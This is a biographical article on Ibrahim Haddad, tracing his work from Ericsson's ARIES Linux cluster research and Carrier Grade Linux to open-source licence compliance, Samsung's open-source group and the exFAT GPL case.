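# Ibrahim Haddad: A Career from Ericsson Research and Samsung to LF AI &amp; Data

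## Education and Linux research for telecom networks

Ibrahim Haddad is a computer scientist who has spent most of his career managing open-source software at large companies and the non-profits they support. He started at Ericsson Research in Montréal, then moved to Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), an industry consortium for Linux. He later worked for Motorola, Palm, Hewlett-Packard and Samsung Research, and in between for the Linux Foundation, the non-profit home of Linux and many other projects. He returned to the foundation to lead its two bodies for open-source AI, LF AI & Data and the PyTorch Foundation. An event page published by late 2025 lists him as Head of Infotainment at Volvo Cars.

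Source code is the text that programmers write, and an open-source licence lets anyone see, use, change and share it under stated conditions that vary by licence. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is covered by the GNU General Public License (GPL). Anyone who distributes a GPL program, or a work derived from it, must offer the source under the same licence, a condition called copyleft. BSD-type licences have no copyleft, so a company can build BSD code into a closed product and keep its changes private.

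A company's upstream is the project from which it takes code. If the company changes the code, it can maintain the changes alone, which usually means refitting them to each new release, or it can send them upstream and ask the project's maintainers to adopt them. The maintainers can refuse. In October 2004, Haddad described two Ericsson programs in *Critical Server Needs and the Linux Kernel*. Ericsson had released both under the GPL and announced them on the kernel developers' mailing list, but neither was in the kernel yet.

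### From Byblos to Montréal

In 1992 Walid Keyrouz, who taught computer science at the Lebanese American University (LAU), brought a shoebox of floppy disks to class and told the students to have a look at Linux. Batakji recounts in *Alumnus Ibrahim Haddad on Open Source, Inquiring Minds and the Jobs of the Future* that Haddad took the box home and sat up at night with the disks for the rest of his time at university. He earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in 1996 and a master's in 1998, according to LAU's *Ibrahim Haddad ‘98* (2009), then left for Canada to begin a doctorate at Concordia University in Montréal.

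About a year later, a manager at Ericsson, the Swedish maker of telecom equipment, came across a paper Haddad had published, looked him up in the Yellow Pages and offered him a job. Haddad told Batakji that he accepted because of one question, whether companies could develop open-source software together and use it to replace what telecom networks ran on at the time.

He was a doctoral candidate throughout his years at Ericsson and graduated in 2006. His dissertation, listed in Érudit's *Theses and dissertations published in 2006*, was titled *The HAS architecture: a highly available and scalable cluster architecture for Web servers*. *Experimental Studies of Scalability in Clustered Web Systems* (Haddad and Butler, 2004), presented two years earlier at a parallel-processing conference in Santa Fe, covered the scalability half of that subject. His doctorate and his job both dealt with much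 the same problem of how to make a group of cheap computers behave like one large, dependable server.

### ARIES and the load-balancing problem

Ericsson Research Canada began the ARIES (Advanced Research on Internet E-Servers) project in January 2000. The team wanted to know whether a cluster, a group of computers that works as a single server, could meet carrier-grade demands using Linux and other open-source software. In *Open-Source Web Servers*, Haddad explained what the telecom industry means by carrier-grade: 24-hour access, statistically guaranteed limits on delay, capacity that grows linearly as the operator adds machines, and a guaranteed minimum of transactions per second.

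The team first worked on how to distribute incoming requests across a cluster. *Linux on Carrier Grade Web Servers*, an April 2001 article by Haddad, reported tests of the Linux Virtual Server, an open-source package that puts one computer, the director, in front of all the others. Users see only the director's address. When a request arrives, the director picks a server, records the connection in a table, rewrites the packet's destination address and forwards the packet. The reply goes back through the director, which rewrites the source address so that the reply seems to come from the address the user contacted. The simplest scheduling rule for choosing a server gives each one a turn, and another picks the server with the fewest open connections. Both have weighted versions that send more work to more powerful machines.

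The team put eight servers behind one director and used 18 other computers to generate web requests. The cluster handled at most 1,790 connections per second through the director, compared with over 7,116 when the computers sent requests straight to the servers. The director therefore reduced the cluster's capacity by about three quarters. Haddad thought this setup was good enough for small and mid-size sites but too slow for the servers Ericsson was building. The package also offered two other methods, including direct routing, in which the servers reply to users without going back through the director. *HA-OSCAR*, a November 2003 Linux Journal article by Haddad and two co-authors, described direct routing as the version that had proven scalable.

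### The web-server benchmark

In the next experiment, the team left out the director and compared the web servers, the programs that answer requests for pages. They tested Apache, then the most widely used web server, in both its stable version 1.3.14 and an early test release, 2.08a. The other two servers, Jigsaw and Tomcat, were written in Java.

Haddad described a cluster of 16 processor cards, each a 500 MHz Pentium III with 512 MB of memory. Eight had no disks. Two of the eight with disks served as master nodes, which supplied files and start-up instructions to the rest, and one could stand in for the other. For the tests, the team started the remaining six as if they were diskless, so that all the machines under test had the same set-up. A diskless card got its settings from the network, downloaded a kernel and a small file system that it held in memory, and started its web server.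 This took less than a minute.

Another 16 computers, directed by a controller, generated the traffic with a program called WebBench. Each imitated web browsers by requesting a file, recording the response without displaying it, and immediately sending another request. The files totaled 61 MB and were kept on shared storage that every processor read over the network. The team ran each web server on 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 processors and set WebBench to split the traffic equally among them.

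Haddad gave Apache's average rates on one processor and on eight. The last column below compares the eight-processor rate with eight times the one-processor rate, which is what linear scaling would give.

| Web server | Requests per second, one processor | Requests per second, eight processors | Share of linear scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 1.3.14 | 828 | 4,152 | about 63% |
| Apache 2.08a | 846 | 4,434 | about 66% |

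The newer Apache was about 2% faster on one processor and 6.8% faster on eight, where its rate also fluctuated less as the number of clients rose. The Java servers were much slower, with Tomcat peaking at 60 requests per second on one processor and Jigsaw at 39. Jigsaw's result surprised the team, although its makers had intended it for trying out new techniques, not for heavy industrial use.

Apache 2.08a averaged 4,434 requests a second on eight processors, about 66% of the 6,768 expected from eight times the single-processor rate of 846. Haddad based his conclusion that the servers showed "near-linear scalability" on the highest rate that each size of cluster reached, divided by the number of processors. The rates in the table are instead averages over a run in which the number of simulated clients gradually increased. If the first few clients together send 800 requests a second, one processor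 is almost fully loaded, but eight processors receive only 100 requests a second each. This early period lowers the eight-processor average but doesn't affect the peak rate.

The earlier experiment allows a rough check. In it, eight processors of the same type handled 7,116 connections per second when the traffic went straight to them, or about 890 each. In the later experiment, a single processor running Apache 2.08a reached 1,053 requests per second before its network card driver crashed, a fault the team later fixed with the card's manufacturer. By those peaks, the cluster reached about 84% of linear scaling. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different numbers of traffic machines and the single processor might have gone higher with a working driver. Still, 84% is much closer to Haddad's description than 66%.

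Haddad reported that the rate per processor fell slowly as the cluster grew, most clearly beyond eight processors, and he named two causes that had little to do with Apache. One was the shared storage. Hundreds of clients were requesting files that every processor had to fetch from the same place, and a queue there would slow the whole cluster however fast the web servers were. The Java servers also got the software that runs Java programs from shared storage.

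The other cause was a shortage of test traffic. Once sixteen machines are sending as many requests as they can, each extra processor gets a smaller share of the same total, so the rate per processor falls even if every processor has capacity left. Haddad suspected that this had happened to Apache on more than six processors. If so, the figures for eight processors are only a minimum for what the cluster could handle. Ericsson later expanded the test bench to 63 machines so that the team could repeat some of the runs.

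Results on speed and scaling were fairly encouraging for clusters of up to 12 processors. The benchmark did not test what happens when a machine fails, which matters at least as much on a telephone network.

### Keeping a cluster running

At a meeting at Ericsson Research Canada in July 2001, Haddad argued that designers of computing clusters should plan for failure. He began with the needs of telecom companies, but the discussion soon turned to scientific computing, where people expected clusters of tens of thousands of machines, some of which would always be breaking down. The meeting led to HA-OSCAR, a high-availability version of the open-source package OSCAR, which was used to set up scientific clusters. Haddad led the project with Chokchai Leangsuksun of Louisiana Tech University and Stephen Scott of Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

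An ordinary OSCAR cluster had a single head node, the machine that controls the others, so the whole cluster went down if it failed. HA-OSCAR added a second head node. In the simpler design, which the group chose to build first, the spare monitors the main head node and takes over when it stops responding. In the more ambitious design, both nodes work all the time, which makes better use of the hardware, but if one fails, the other has to carry the whole load, in theory with half the capacity during busy hours. This design is also harder to build, and a failure can leave the two nodes with conflicting data. According to the Linux Journal article, the group also had to decide whether to keep its own modified kernel or submit its changes upstream, and it chose to submit them.

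dblp's *Ibrahim Haddad*, a bibliography of computer-science papers, shows how steadily this work continued: a paper on highly available Linux clusters in 2001, one on secure carrier-class clusters in 2002 and several with Leangsuksun in 2004 and 2005.

Ericsson was also publishing its own code to fill gaps that its researchers found in Linux. In the October 2004 article, Haddad described three examples. TIPC lets programs on different machines in a cluster exchange messages, and he said it was 35% faster than TCP, the internet's standard protocol for this. Ericsson offered it under a choice of the BSD licence or the GPL. DigSig blocks untrusted software by having an administrator sign each approved program with a private key. The kernel then refuses to run any program whose signature is missing or wrong. AEM lets a program react to events as they occur instead of sitting idle while it waits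 for a reply. DigSig and AEM were both released under the GPL, and neither had made it into the kernel. After Ericsson released AEM in February 2003, kernel developers sent many comments, and its developers changed the design in response.

Haddad saw those developers' priorities firsthand at the Ottawa Linux Symposium in summer 2004. He spent the first ten minutes of his talk on the telecom industry's move to open platforms, and the audience showed little interest. They started asking questions when he turned to the code. In *Keeping Up with Carrier Grade*, Haddad concluded that "source code is king" in this community.

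### OSDL and Carrier Grade Linux

One company could fill only some of the gaps, and its competitors needed many of the same features. OSDL gave the companies a place to agree on a list of those features. Enterprise Systems Journal's *OSDL Previews Data Center Linux Spec* (2002) reported that OSDL's sponsors included software companies and hardware makers, which supplied machines for testing. OSDL set up a Carrier Grade Linux working group in January 2002 and completed a first specification that August.

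Carrier Grade Linux is a set of requirements, not an installable version of Linux. According to Haddad's July 2004 *Linux Journal* column, *EOF*, the group's member companies wrote down what a telecom system needs from Linux, then looked for open-source projects that already provided it. Where they found none, the group started or supported a new one. Version 2.0, of October 2003, had nine categories of requirements, including clustering, security, availability and tools for finding faults. Some requirements, such as support for diskless machines and for starting a computer over the network, would have been familiar to the ARIES team. According to Linux Today's *Carrier Grade Linux, Up a Level*, version 3.0 called for 99.999 percent availability, which allows a little over five minutes of downtime a year.

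The working group had a subgroup to get the required features built and added to Linux, but in August 2004 Haddad warned that it might not have enough people and money. Some members were also new to working with kernel developers. In October 2002 the group had invited one of them, Greg Kroah-Hartman, to explain how to do this.

Haddad wrote all of this while still at Ericsson, which the October 2004 article lists as his employer. The Linux Foundation's *clustering white papers* list shows him publishing as a member of OSDL by June 2005, so he changed jobs within those eight months. According to Automotive Linux Summit's *Ibrahim Haddad*, a 2012 speaker biography, he spent five years at Ericsson and ran OSDL's global telecommunications initiatives.

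Carrier Grade Linux already had some adopters by the time Haddad arrived. In mid-2005, more than 18 suppliers of telecom platforms included it in their products, and five Linux distributions had registered as meeting version 2.0, according to Linux Today's *Carrier Grade Linux*. The article gives no figure for network operators beyond "an increasing number", though their choice would settle the question that had drawn Haddad to Ericsson. Haddad chaired OSDL's telecommunication conference in 2006 and received his doctorate the same year.

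## Motorola, Palm and the writing on open-source compliance

Haddad was still at OSDL in September 2006, according to the byline of Linux Journal's *Linux and Open Source in Telecommunications*. By then he managed a mobile-phone initiative as well as Carrier Grade Linux. The article lists Motorola, his next employer, among the newest companies in the Carrier Grade group. At Motorola he ran the Open Source Technology Group, according to Automotive Linux Summit, which gives no dates. The only firm date for his time there is 2007, when he won an award at the company's innovation conference. None of his biographies describes the group's work.

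Palm, a maker of handheld devices, had hired Haddad as Director of Open Source by June 2009. That month it released a phone running its new operating system, webOS, and about two weeks later published the system's open-source packages at opensource.palm.com. Haddad led the company's Open Source Review Board, which LAU described as a clearinghouse for everything Palm did with open source. He also handled relations with developers, industry groups and the press, and lectured on open source at Berkeley that summer.

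Haddad's work with Hewlett-Packard is harder to date. OpenForum Europe's *Dr. Ibrahim Haddad* and GOTC's *Special Guests Conference Guests* both list it directly after Palm, without dates, and the 2012 Automotive Linux Summit biography omits it. Hewlett-Packard bought Palm in 2010, so the job could have come with the purchase. But the Linux Foundation's *15 Facts You Must Know About MeeGo*, written just after the Computex trade show, shows that Haddad was the foundation's director of technology and alliances by about June 2010. An automatically compiled profile on me.sh lists him as a consultant for Hewlett-Packard from 2010 to 2012, alongside the foundation job. Its dates deserve little weight, because it also lists him at the foundation continuously from 2010 and omits his years at Samsung.

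According to the Linux Foundation's *FOSS Compliance*, his main work at the foundation was on Linux for mobile devices, chiefly MeeGo. Intel and Nokia had merged their two mobile Linux projects into MeeGo in February 2010 and placed it with the foundation. It was meant for phones, tablets, televisions and in-car systems. Haddad reported in *Introduction to the MeeGo Software Platform* that anyone submitting a change to MeeGo also had to submit it upstream. The article's byline gives his title as "Director of Technical Alliances", which differs slightly from the usual one. By 2013 he was speaking for Samsung. Batakji's account of his career omits this first period at the foundation.

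### The papers and the book

In *Open-Source Compliance*, published in Linux Journal in September 2009 while he was at Palm, Haddad argued that companies now had to use engineering practices to manage risks they had once managed by contract. A company that buys proprietary software can settle the legal risks when it negotiates the contract. Companies don't negotiate open-source licences, though, and one product may contain code from thousands of people under dozens of licences. Companies that failed to manage the risks could face damages, blocked shipments or recalls, and might have to give competitors source code they had meant to keep secret.

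The Linux Foundation launched its Open Compliance Program in August 2010. It offered training, self-assessment checklists and a standard format for reporting licences, according to Linux Magazine's *Open Compliance Program Releases New Resources*. It also included some small tools, one of which checked how programs link to each other. OpenView's *A Software Lawyer's Take on the Linux Foundation's NEW Open Compliance Program* (2010) calls the aim noble but questions whether the tools would run on the right operating system to be much use.

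Haddad wrote a series of papers for the programme. The fifth, *Achieving FOSS Compliance in the Enterprise* (Haddad, 2010), appeared that December and examines a sample process from end to end. *Publishing Source Code for FOSS Compliance* provides checklists for use before and after a company releases its source code.

His free book, *Open Source Compliance in the Enterprise*, came out in November 2016, while he was at Samsung. The first edition had 149 pages and, according to Linux Foundation (2016), nine chapters. Linux.com ran a weekly series of articles on compliance under his name until March 2017, many of them adapted from the book. The second edition followed in December 2018, with more than 200 pages and contributions from Shane Coughlan and Kate Stewart. Linux Foundation's *New Ebook Offers Comprehensive Guide to Open Source Compliance* (2018) lists new material on company mergers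 and the OpenChain and SPDX standards.

### A phone with three kinds of code

Suppose a company is building a phone with the Linux kernel, which its engineers have changed in places, and a compression library under a BSD-type licence. The phone also needs a driver, the software the kernel uses to operate a chip, and the chip's maker supplies this as a proprietary program.

| Part | Licence | What the company has to do |
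|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | GPL, version 2 | Include the licence text, mark the files it changed, and supply the source of the exact version on the phone, with the scripts that build it, or a written offer to do so |
| Compression library | BSD-type | Reproduce the copyright notice and licence text; it need not supply source |
| Driver | The chip maker's own | Follow the contract, unless the driver is a work derived from the kernel, in which case the GPL applies to it as well |

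Haddad's 2009 process had six steps and ended when the review board approved a package. *Recommended Open Source Compliance Practices for the Enterprise* (Haddad, 2019) set out ten steps, five of them after approval: identification, audit, resolving issues, reviews, approval, registration, notices, verification, publication and a further verification. The added steps matter to the phone's buyer because approval alone does not give anyone the source code.

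### Finding and checking the code

Under the Linux Foundation's *Using Open Source Code*, a guide to which Haddad contributed, an engineer who wants to use the compression library first fills in an online form about the package and its intended use. The form opens a ticket, which stays with the package through the later steps. Any approval covers only that use in that product. The auditing staff also scan the whole platform every few weeks, because some code gets in without a form.

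The driver comes from outside, so the purchasing staff have to make the supplier disclose any open-source code in it. If the supplier sends only a binary, the form of the program that the machine runs, the phone company needs confirmation, such as a scan report, that it contains no open-source code. Otherwise, the company may ship code whose license conditions it has never read, and it is still responsible for meeting them because it distributes the phone.

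Next, the auditing staff run a scanning tool over all the source code, including the company's own programs, since an engineer may have pasted in a few open-source lines. The tool reports the components, licences and matches it finds. The staff also keep an untouched copy of every package as downloaded, to compare later with the modified version. A company that loses track of its changes to the kernel may publish the original source without them. The Linux Foundation's *4 Common Open Source License Compliance Failures and How to Avoid Them* (2017) describes this failure.

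The auditors then go through each file the tool flagged. If they find GPL code in the phone's proprietary mail program, the compliance officer sends the engineers a description of the problem, a proposed fix and a deadline. The engineers may have to rewrite that part, and the auditors can scan it again. In the 2009 article, Haddad advised companies to rely on their build tools for a record of who changed what, because engineers forget.

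### The reviews and the driver

Two reviews follow. A lawyer establishes which licence each component arrived under and decides which licence the company will release it under. The company can release the BSD library under its own terms, as long as the original notices stay with it, but must release the kernel under the GPL.

In the architecture review, the compliance officer and an engineer use a diagram to work out how the open-source and proprietary parts interact. In Haddad's 2009 version, they record which components run inside the kernel, how programs link to each other and which header files they share. Header files hold the definitions that let one piece of code use another. A question about the driver comes up at this stage.

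A driver that runs as an ordinary program and uses only the kernel's normal system calls is fairly unlikely to count as a derived work, because a note attached to the kernel's licence excludes such programs from the definition. Many drivers instead load into the kernel and call its internal functions, and developers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that makes them derived works. A driver first written for another operating system has a stronger claim to be an independent work than one written for Linux from the start.

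Haddad's process gathers the facts a lawyer would need to settle this. If the reviewers find a conflict, the ticket goes back to the engineers, who could ask the chip maker to release the driver's source, move the driver out of the kernel if the hardware allows it, or choose another chip. All of these are much easier before the phone is on sale. A company that skips the review may hear about the problem from outsiders, as happened with Samsung's exFAT driver.

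The 2009 article puts the architecture review before the legal review, while the Linux Foundation guide puts the legal review first. The article's order seems better for this phone, because a lawyer can hardly judge the driver without knowing where it runs. However, the guide describes the process in practice as iterative, so a ticket could go back to the lawyer.

### From approval to publication

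The review board makes the final decision, usually in a face-to-face meeting. It has members from engineering and legal, plus the compliance officer or someone from the open-source programme office, which sets the company's rules for open-source code. Haddad recommended keeping minutes in case someone later asks why the company approved a package. The board also lists the licence obligations and passes the list to the departments that have to meet them.

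The compliance officer records the approved version in an inventory for that product and release. Without this record, the company may not know which kernel source belongs to which phone. The documentation team adds the licence texts and copyright notices to the product documentation. If they omit the library's notice, the company breaks the BSD licence, even though that licence doesn't require it to release any source code.

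Engineers prepare the kernel source for release and mark the files they changed. Before release, the company has to check that this source matches the binary on the phone. Publishing the wrong version is another of the four common failures, and it causes support calls as well as a licence problem. The compliance officer then coordinates publication, typically on a public site like Palm's. If the company never makes the source available, a court may stop it from shipping the phone until it does. Haddad's tenth step is a last check after distribution.

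The phone's next software update starts the process again on a smaller scale. A tool compares the old and new lists of components and reports what the engineers added, updated or removed. New components go through every step. The staff compare each updated component with its previous version line by line and decide whether to scan it again.

### SPDX and OpenChain

Haddad said in *Good Compliance Practices Are Good Engineering Practices*, an interview with Bhartiya (2018), that large companies had become much better at compliance but that many problems still came from suppliers with looser practices. The phone company can follow all ten steps and still receive a driver containing undeclared GPL code.

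SPDX (originally Software Package Data Exchange) is a standard format for listing the components of a piece of software with their licences and copyright notices. It grew out of the licence-report format in the 2010 programme. A supplier can send the list with the code so that the customer doesn't have to work it out again. The list can still be wrong if the supplier never scanned its own code.

OpenChain sets out what a supplier's compliance programme needs, such as a written policy, trained staff and a public contact for licence questions, so that a customer can ask whether the supplier meets the standard. It also offers training material that companies can adapt. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted OpenChain in 2020 and SPDX in 2021.

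It's hard to say how much Haddad influenced either standard. His 2009 article already recommended a policy, training and a way to handle inquiries, but others were giving companies similar advice. Coughlan and Hemel published *FOSS license compliance for companies* (2009) the following month, and Coughlan later managed OpenChain. OpenChain also lets companies organise the work as they like, so they can meet it without following Haddad's ten steps. The standards' influence on Haddad is easier to see. He added chapters on them to the second edition, and in 2019 he advised companies to report licence information in SPDX to reduce errors.

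### Routine engineering and the user's source

Haddad told Bhartiya that "good compliance practices are also good engineering practices." He mainly recommended knowing what is in the code, down to the exact version of each component. A company that knows this can test and upgrade its products more easily, and is better prepared for a software audit if another company wants to buy it. He recommended the process even for software that a company uses only internally, where he saw no licence requirement to meet. However, the GNU Affero General Public License can require a company to offer source code to people who use a program over a network, even if it never gives them a copy.

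He also argued that early compliance is cheaper. The 2017 article on common failures, adapted from his book, states that fixing violations afterwards costs "categorically" more than basic compliance. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible in the case of the phone, since replacing a chip at the design stage takes some engineering time, while replacing it after launch could mean a recall.

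A few lawyers may have to serve thousands of developers, and Haddad warned that an overly burdensome review process would slow people down or give them an excuse to go around it. In 2019 he suggested sorting licences into groups, so that developers could use some straight away and would need a manager's or a lawyer's approval for others. Under his example scheme, the compression library would probably need no individual legal advice, but the driver still would.

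A more basic objection is that a company can follow this process and still fail to give the phone's owner the source code the GPL entitles them to. Haddad's 2019 paper lists four aims for a compliance programme: meeting open-source licences, making open source easier to use, meeting commercial licences and protecting the company's own intellectual property. The owner benefits from the first, but everyone who signs off on the release works for the company. The Linux Foundation's *How to Maintain Open Source Compliance After Code Changes* (2017) says a programme "is of no value unless it is enforced" and suggests making compliance part of employees' performance reviews, which still leaves enforcement to the company.

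Haddad did tell companies never to ignore a compliance inquiry from an outsider. They should acknowledge it, say when they will reply, investigate and tell the person what they found. If there was a violation, they should explain how and when they would fix it. This helps a phone owner who notices that the source code is missing and knows enough to ask for it. Most owners will do neither, so in practice developers and campaigners have to check.

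The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that takes up GPL violations, does some of this work. Two of its staff, Kuhn and Sandler (2017), presented *A Practical Guide to Compliance with the GNU GPL* at an Australian Linux conference. The Conservancy does not appear to have published a critique of Haddad's method. Coughlan and Hemel devoted an earlier part of their 2009 series to establishing whether a violation has occurred, which is the skill an outside checker needs. Such checks are still needed with OpenChain, because a company can meet the standard for its compliance programme and still publish the wrong kernel source for a phone.

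## Building Samsung's open-source group

Haddad joined Samsung Research America in February 2013. In Battery Ventures' *How Open Source Ate Samsung*, he described himself as the first hire for an open-source organisation that would serve all of Samsung. Six months after he joined, his title was Group Leader for Open Source. By 2015 he was Vice President of R&D and Head of the Open Source Innovation Group, according to the Korea Linux Forum (2015).

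Samsung already knew Linux well. Guy Martin, a strategist in Haddad's group who had come from the Linux company Red Hat, said in a conference talk, *Samsung and the Path to Open Source Leadership* (2013), that Samsung first used Linux in a very small number of products in 2002. Ten years later it had Linux and other open-source code in televisions, cameras, phones, printers and home appliances. The company opened an open-source office at its Korean headquarters in 2012 and added the Silicon Valley group the next year.

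Much of the public information about the group's early years comes from articles and interviews published by the Linux Foundation. These accounts are friendly, since Samsung was a Platinum member, the foundation's top level, and Haddad had just left the foundation's staff.

### Why Samsung wanted upstream developers

Haddad told the Linux Foundation in 2013 that Samsung had mostly used other people's open-source code and contributed to a few projects. It now wanted influence over the components that its products shared. Maintainers tend to listen to people who have already done good work on their project.

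The other reason was the effort of maintaining private changes. The TODO Group, an association of companies with open-source programmes, uses Samsung as one of the main examples in its guide *Improve Your Open Source Development Impact*. Product teams in consumer electronics work to tight schedules, so they are tempted to skip the upstream work, and their developers rarely have time to do it later.

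Haddad said in the guide that his group's upstream work had made the kernel code in Samsung's products easier to maintain, but he gave no figures.

### How the group worked

A product team could ask the group for a particular feature in the Linux kernel. The group's developers wrote it, gave it to the product team and submitted it upstream. These developers had blanket approval to contribute to several projects. For Samsung's other developers, the level of approval required depended on whether they were sending a bug fix, adding a feature or starting a new project.

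Haddad mainly looked for people who already maintained or contributed to projects that Samsung used. Mauro Carvalho Chehab, a kernel maintainer, joined Samsung on 4 July 2013, according to a later change he made to the kernel's files. In November 2014 he put the group's e-mail address on his entries in the kernel's list of maintainers.

The group guaranteed its developers at least half their time for upstream projects. They spent the rest helping product and research teams, which included some mentoring. The guarantee protected them from product teams, which, according to the TODO Group guide, often try to take over an open-source developer's time. A maintainer left with no time for the project may find another employer.

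The group's working conditions were unusual for Samsung. Its developers could work from home, and by the time of the TODO Group guide only a few were in the Silicon Valley offices. They had Linux computers, internal chat and their own code servers. Haddad also required them to choose conferences and speak at them. He and Martin had built what the Linux Foundation called a "bubble" inside the company, with tools and habits like those of an open-source firm. Haddad said the more flexible computer set-up took years to negotiate.

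### From one person to 40

According to the same Linux Foundation article, the group had grown from Haddad alone to 40 people, 30 of them developers, in "almost two years", which dates the count to about the end of 2014. The group was recruiting maintainers and key contributors from 23 projects, including the Linux kernel, the media packages GStreamer and FFmpeg, the browser engines Blink and WebKit, and Wayland, a system that lets Linux programs draw windows on a screen.

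The group had 40 people, about one for every thousand of Samsung's more than 40,000 software engineers, which helps explain why mentoring was part of the job. It planned to double in size "in the coming years" and eventually to hire more junior developers, but it is unclear whether it ever reached 80 people.

### Samsung's rank in the Linux kernel

The Linux Foundation described Samsung as a top-ten contributor to the kernel in 2013 and a top-five contributor in early 2015. Both descriptions were correct at the time. The foundation's periodic reports on kernel development rank companies by how many changes their developers contributed. Samsung was eighth in the 2012 report, the rank Haddad quoted in his 2013 interview, and seventh in the next one, as GMA News reported. It was fourth in the February 2015 report (Linux Foundation, 2015).

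| Report | Kernel versions covered | Samsung's place among companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.6.36 to 3.2 | 8th |
| September 2013 | 3.3 to 3.10 | 7th |
| February 2015 | 3.11 to 3.18 | 4th |
| August 2016 | 3.19 to 4.7 | 4th |
| 2017 | 4.8 to 4.13 | 5th |

Samsung's 2016 ranking excludes two larger categories, unpaid volunteers and developers whose employer is unknown. According to the Linux Foundation's *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*, Samsung made 4,338 changes in that period, or about 3.9% of the total. It fell one place in the foundation's 2017 report.

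Samsung was therefore in the top ten before Haddad arrived, and it rose three places in the first full reporting period after he started hiring. His group probably helped, since it employed kernel maintainers. But the reports count changes from the whole company, and developers on Samsung's product teams also contributed to the kernel.

### The exFAT driver

Haddad had been at Samsung for only a few months when a licence violation became public. It concerned a driver for exFAT, a file system that Microsoft created in 2006 for larger flash-storage cards. The Linux kernel needed an added driver to read such cards.

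Yannick Pellet, a vice president at Samsung Research America, gave the company's account in an interview with the Linux Foundation (2013). Samsung had paid an outside contractor to write the driver from the exFAT specification and assumed it would be proprietary. The company's compliance check found no open-source code, so Samsung put a proprietary licence on the driver. The source code leaked in the summer of 2013.

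A student using the name "rxrz" posted a leaked Samsung driver on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Free Software Robin Hood Liberates Leaked Samsung Code*, a Linux.com summary of a Wired story, reports that the student considered the driver open source under the GPL because it contained code from the Linux kernel.

That reasoning is incomplete, since the GPL requires source only from those who distribute a program. The Software Freedom Conservancy established that Samsung had distributed the driver. In *Conservancy Helps Samsung Resolve GPL Compliance Matter Amicably* (2013), it reported finding similar code in a Samsung tablet, in binary form only, which violated section 3 of GPL version 2.

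The Conservancy worked on the case with Haddad and others. By 16 August 2013 Samsung had published the driver's source under the GPL on its open-source website. The Conservancy said the release included all the relevant code and praised Samsung for acting quickly. It also thanked the company for discussing the case in public, since most companies in this position ask for privacy.

The two accounts are mostly consistent, but Pellet's leaves out the tablet. Pellet said that "the community" found the GPL code and that Samsung's own investigation confirmed it, then presented the release as an example of Samsung trying to do the right thing. From this account, a reader could mistake the episode for an accident involving unreleased code, when Samsung had been selling a product that broke the licence.

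Outside developers were less impressed. In *Re: add exFAT driver*, a September 2013 message to the kernel mailing list, a developer wrote that it "took the Software Freedom Conservancy to get them to release the code". Samsung was by then paying a group to work with upstream projects, but this developer, who was offering to do some of that work for free, could not find the right person to ask. The developer had searched for two of the driver's programmers and tried the inquiry form on Samsung's website, without getting a reply. In the same discussion, Kroah-Hartman (2013), the kernel developer who had advised the Carrier Grade Linux group, wanted Samsung's approval before merging the driver. He agreed that the kernel's rules didn't require it and called it a matter of being nice.

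Accounts of the cause also differ. Pellet blamed a missed piece of code. Sandler (2019), in *Microsoft & exFAT*, wrote for the Conservancy that the violation arose mainly from complications around Microsoft's exFAT patents. Microsoft was known at the time for demanding patent fees from companies that distributed Linux. The patents may explain why Samsung wanted a closed driver, but not how kernel code got into it or why the check missed it.

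Corbet (2019), the editor of the Linux news site LWN, wrote that the code on GitHub had never had a free licence. That is hard to reconcile with the Conservancy's account unless Corbet meant only the leaked copy and not the version Samsung released afterwards. Samsung's code did reach the kernel after Microsoft announced in August 2019 that it wanted exFAT support there. Linux 5.4 included a driver based on old Samsung code, according to Phoronix's *Linux's exFAT Driver Looking To Still Be Replaced By A Newer Driver*. The driver went into the staging area, which is for code that still needs work, and developers were already preparing to replace it with one based on newer Samsung code.

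### The distrust that remained

Haddad spoke about Samsung's reputation at a Linux Foundation conference in February 2015. He said the company was contributing to the kernel and more than 25 other projects, but "people think we're doing the opposite." He partly blamed several licence problems in recent years, including one "last August" that Samsung had fixed within two weeks.

The Linux Foundation report of the talk doesn't name that case. Read literally, "last August" would mean August 2014, but the description matches the exFAT driver, which Samsung released in August 2013. He was probably talking about exFAT, and either he or the writer got the year wrong. The two-week claim is hard to check because neither Samsung nor the Conservancy said when the company learned of the violation.

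Haddad said that Samsung, which took software from thousands of partners, had run into every common type of compliance failure "multiple times." His group had cut the company's policy to roughly one sentence requiring any outside code to go through a process. Developers who wanted the title of software architect had to take courses on compliance and open-source development. Haddad said the number of mistakes had fallen over the previous three or four years, but his group had existed for only two, so some of the improvement must have begun before it.

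He also argued that the August problem would not have happened if every supplier had met the basic goals then being drafted for OpenChain. This seems fair for the exFAT driver, since the contractor was better placed than Samsung to know where the code had come from.

### The 2018 study of open-source AI

In 2018 Haddad asked friends at the Linux Foundation for a market study of open-source AI. He wanted to know how far the technology had come, how fragmented the field was and which companies were doing what. He later told Batakji that the study examined the top 30 projects.

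The book that the foundation published that May, *Open Source AI: Projects, Insights, and Trends*, covers 16 projects. The study may have started with a list of 30, or Haddad may have misremembered the number. The book runs to more than 100 pages and names Haddad as the author, according to the Linux Foundation's *Free Ebook Offers Insight on 16 Open Source AI Projects* (2018). The projects include TensorFlow and Caffe, used for building neural networks, and Apache Spark, used for processing large amounts of data.

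For each project, the book describes its history, its code and the contributions recorded on GitHub. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI* lists three main findings:

- Several projects had benefited greatly from joining an incubator, an organisation that takes in young projects and helps them grow.
- Projects with a wider mix of contributors lasted longer and were more likely to survive if a major contributor changed its strategy.
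- Some projects had stopped development, or might soon, as their contributors moved to competitors.

The foundation's summary, "Incubators work", overstates the evidence for the first finding. Sixteen popular projects can provide good examples, but a fair test would also need projects that failed after joining an incubator and similar projects that never joined one. The foundation also hosts projects itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The point about contributors is easier to believe, because a project that relies on one company for most of its work is clearly at risk if that company loses interest.

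### The end of the US group

That same year, Samsung let go of its Wayland developers, who had contributed heavily to the project, in a restructuring of the open-source group, according to Phoronix's *A Look At The Wayland/Weston Development Stats For 2018* (2018). Wayland development continued, and Derek Foreman, who had worked in the group, stayed on for a while as release manager before stepping down, as reported in Phoronix's *Wayland's Current Release Manager Is Stepping Down, Following Samsung's Open-Source Drama*.

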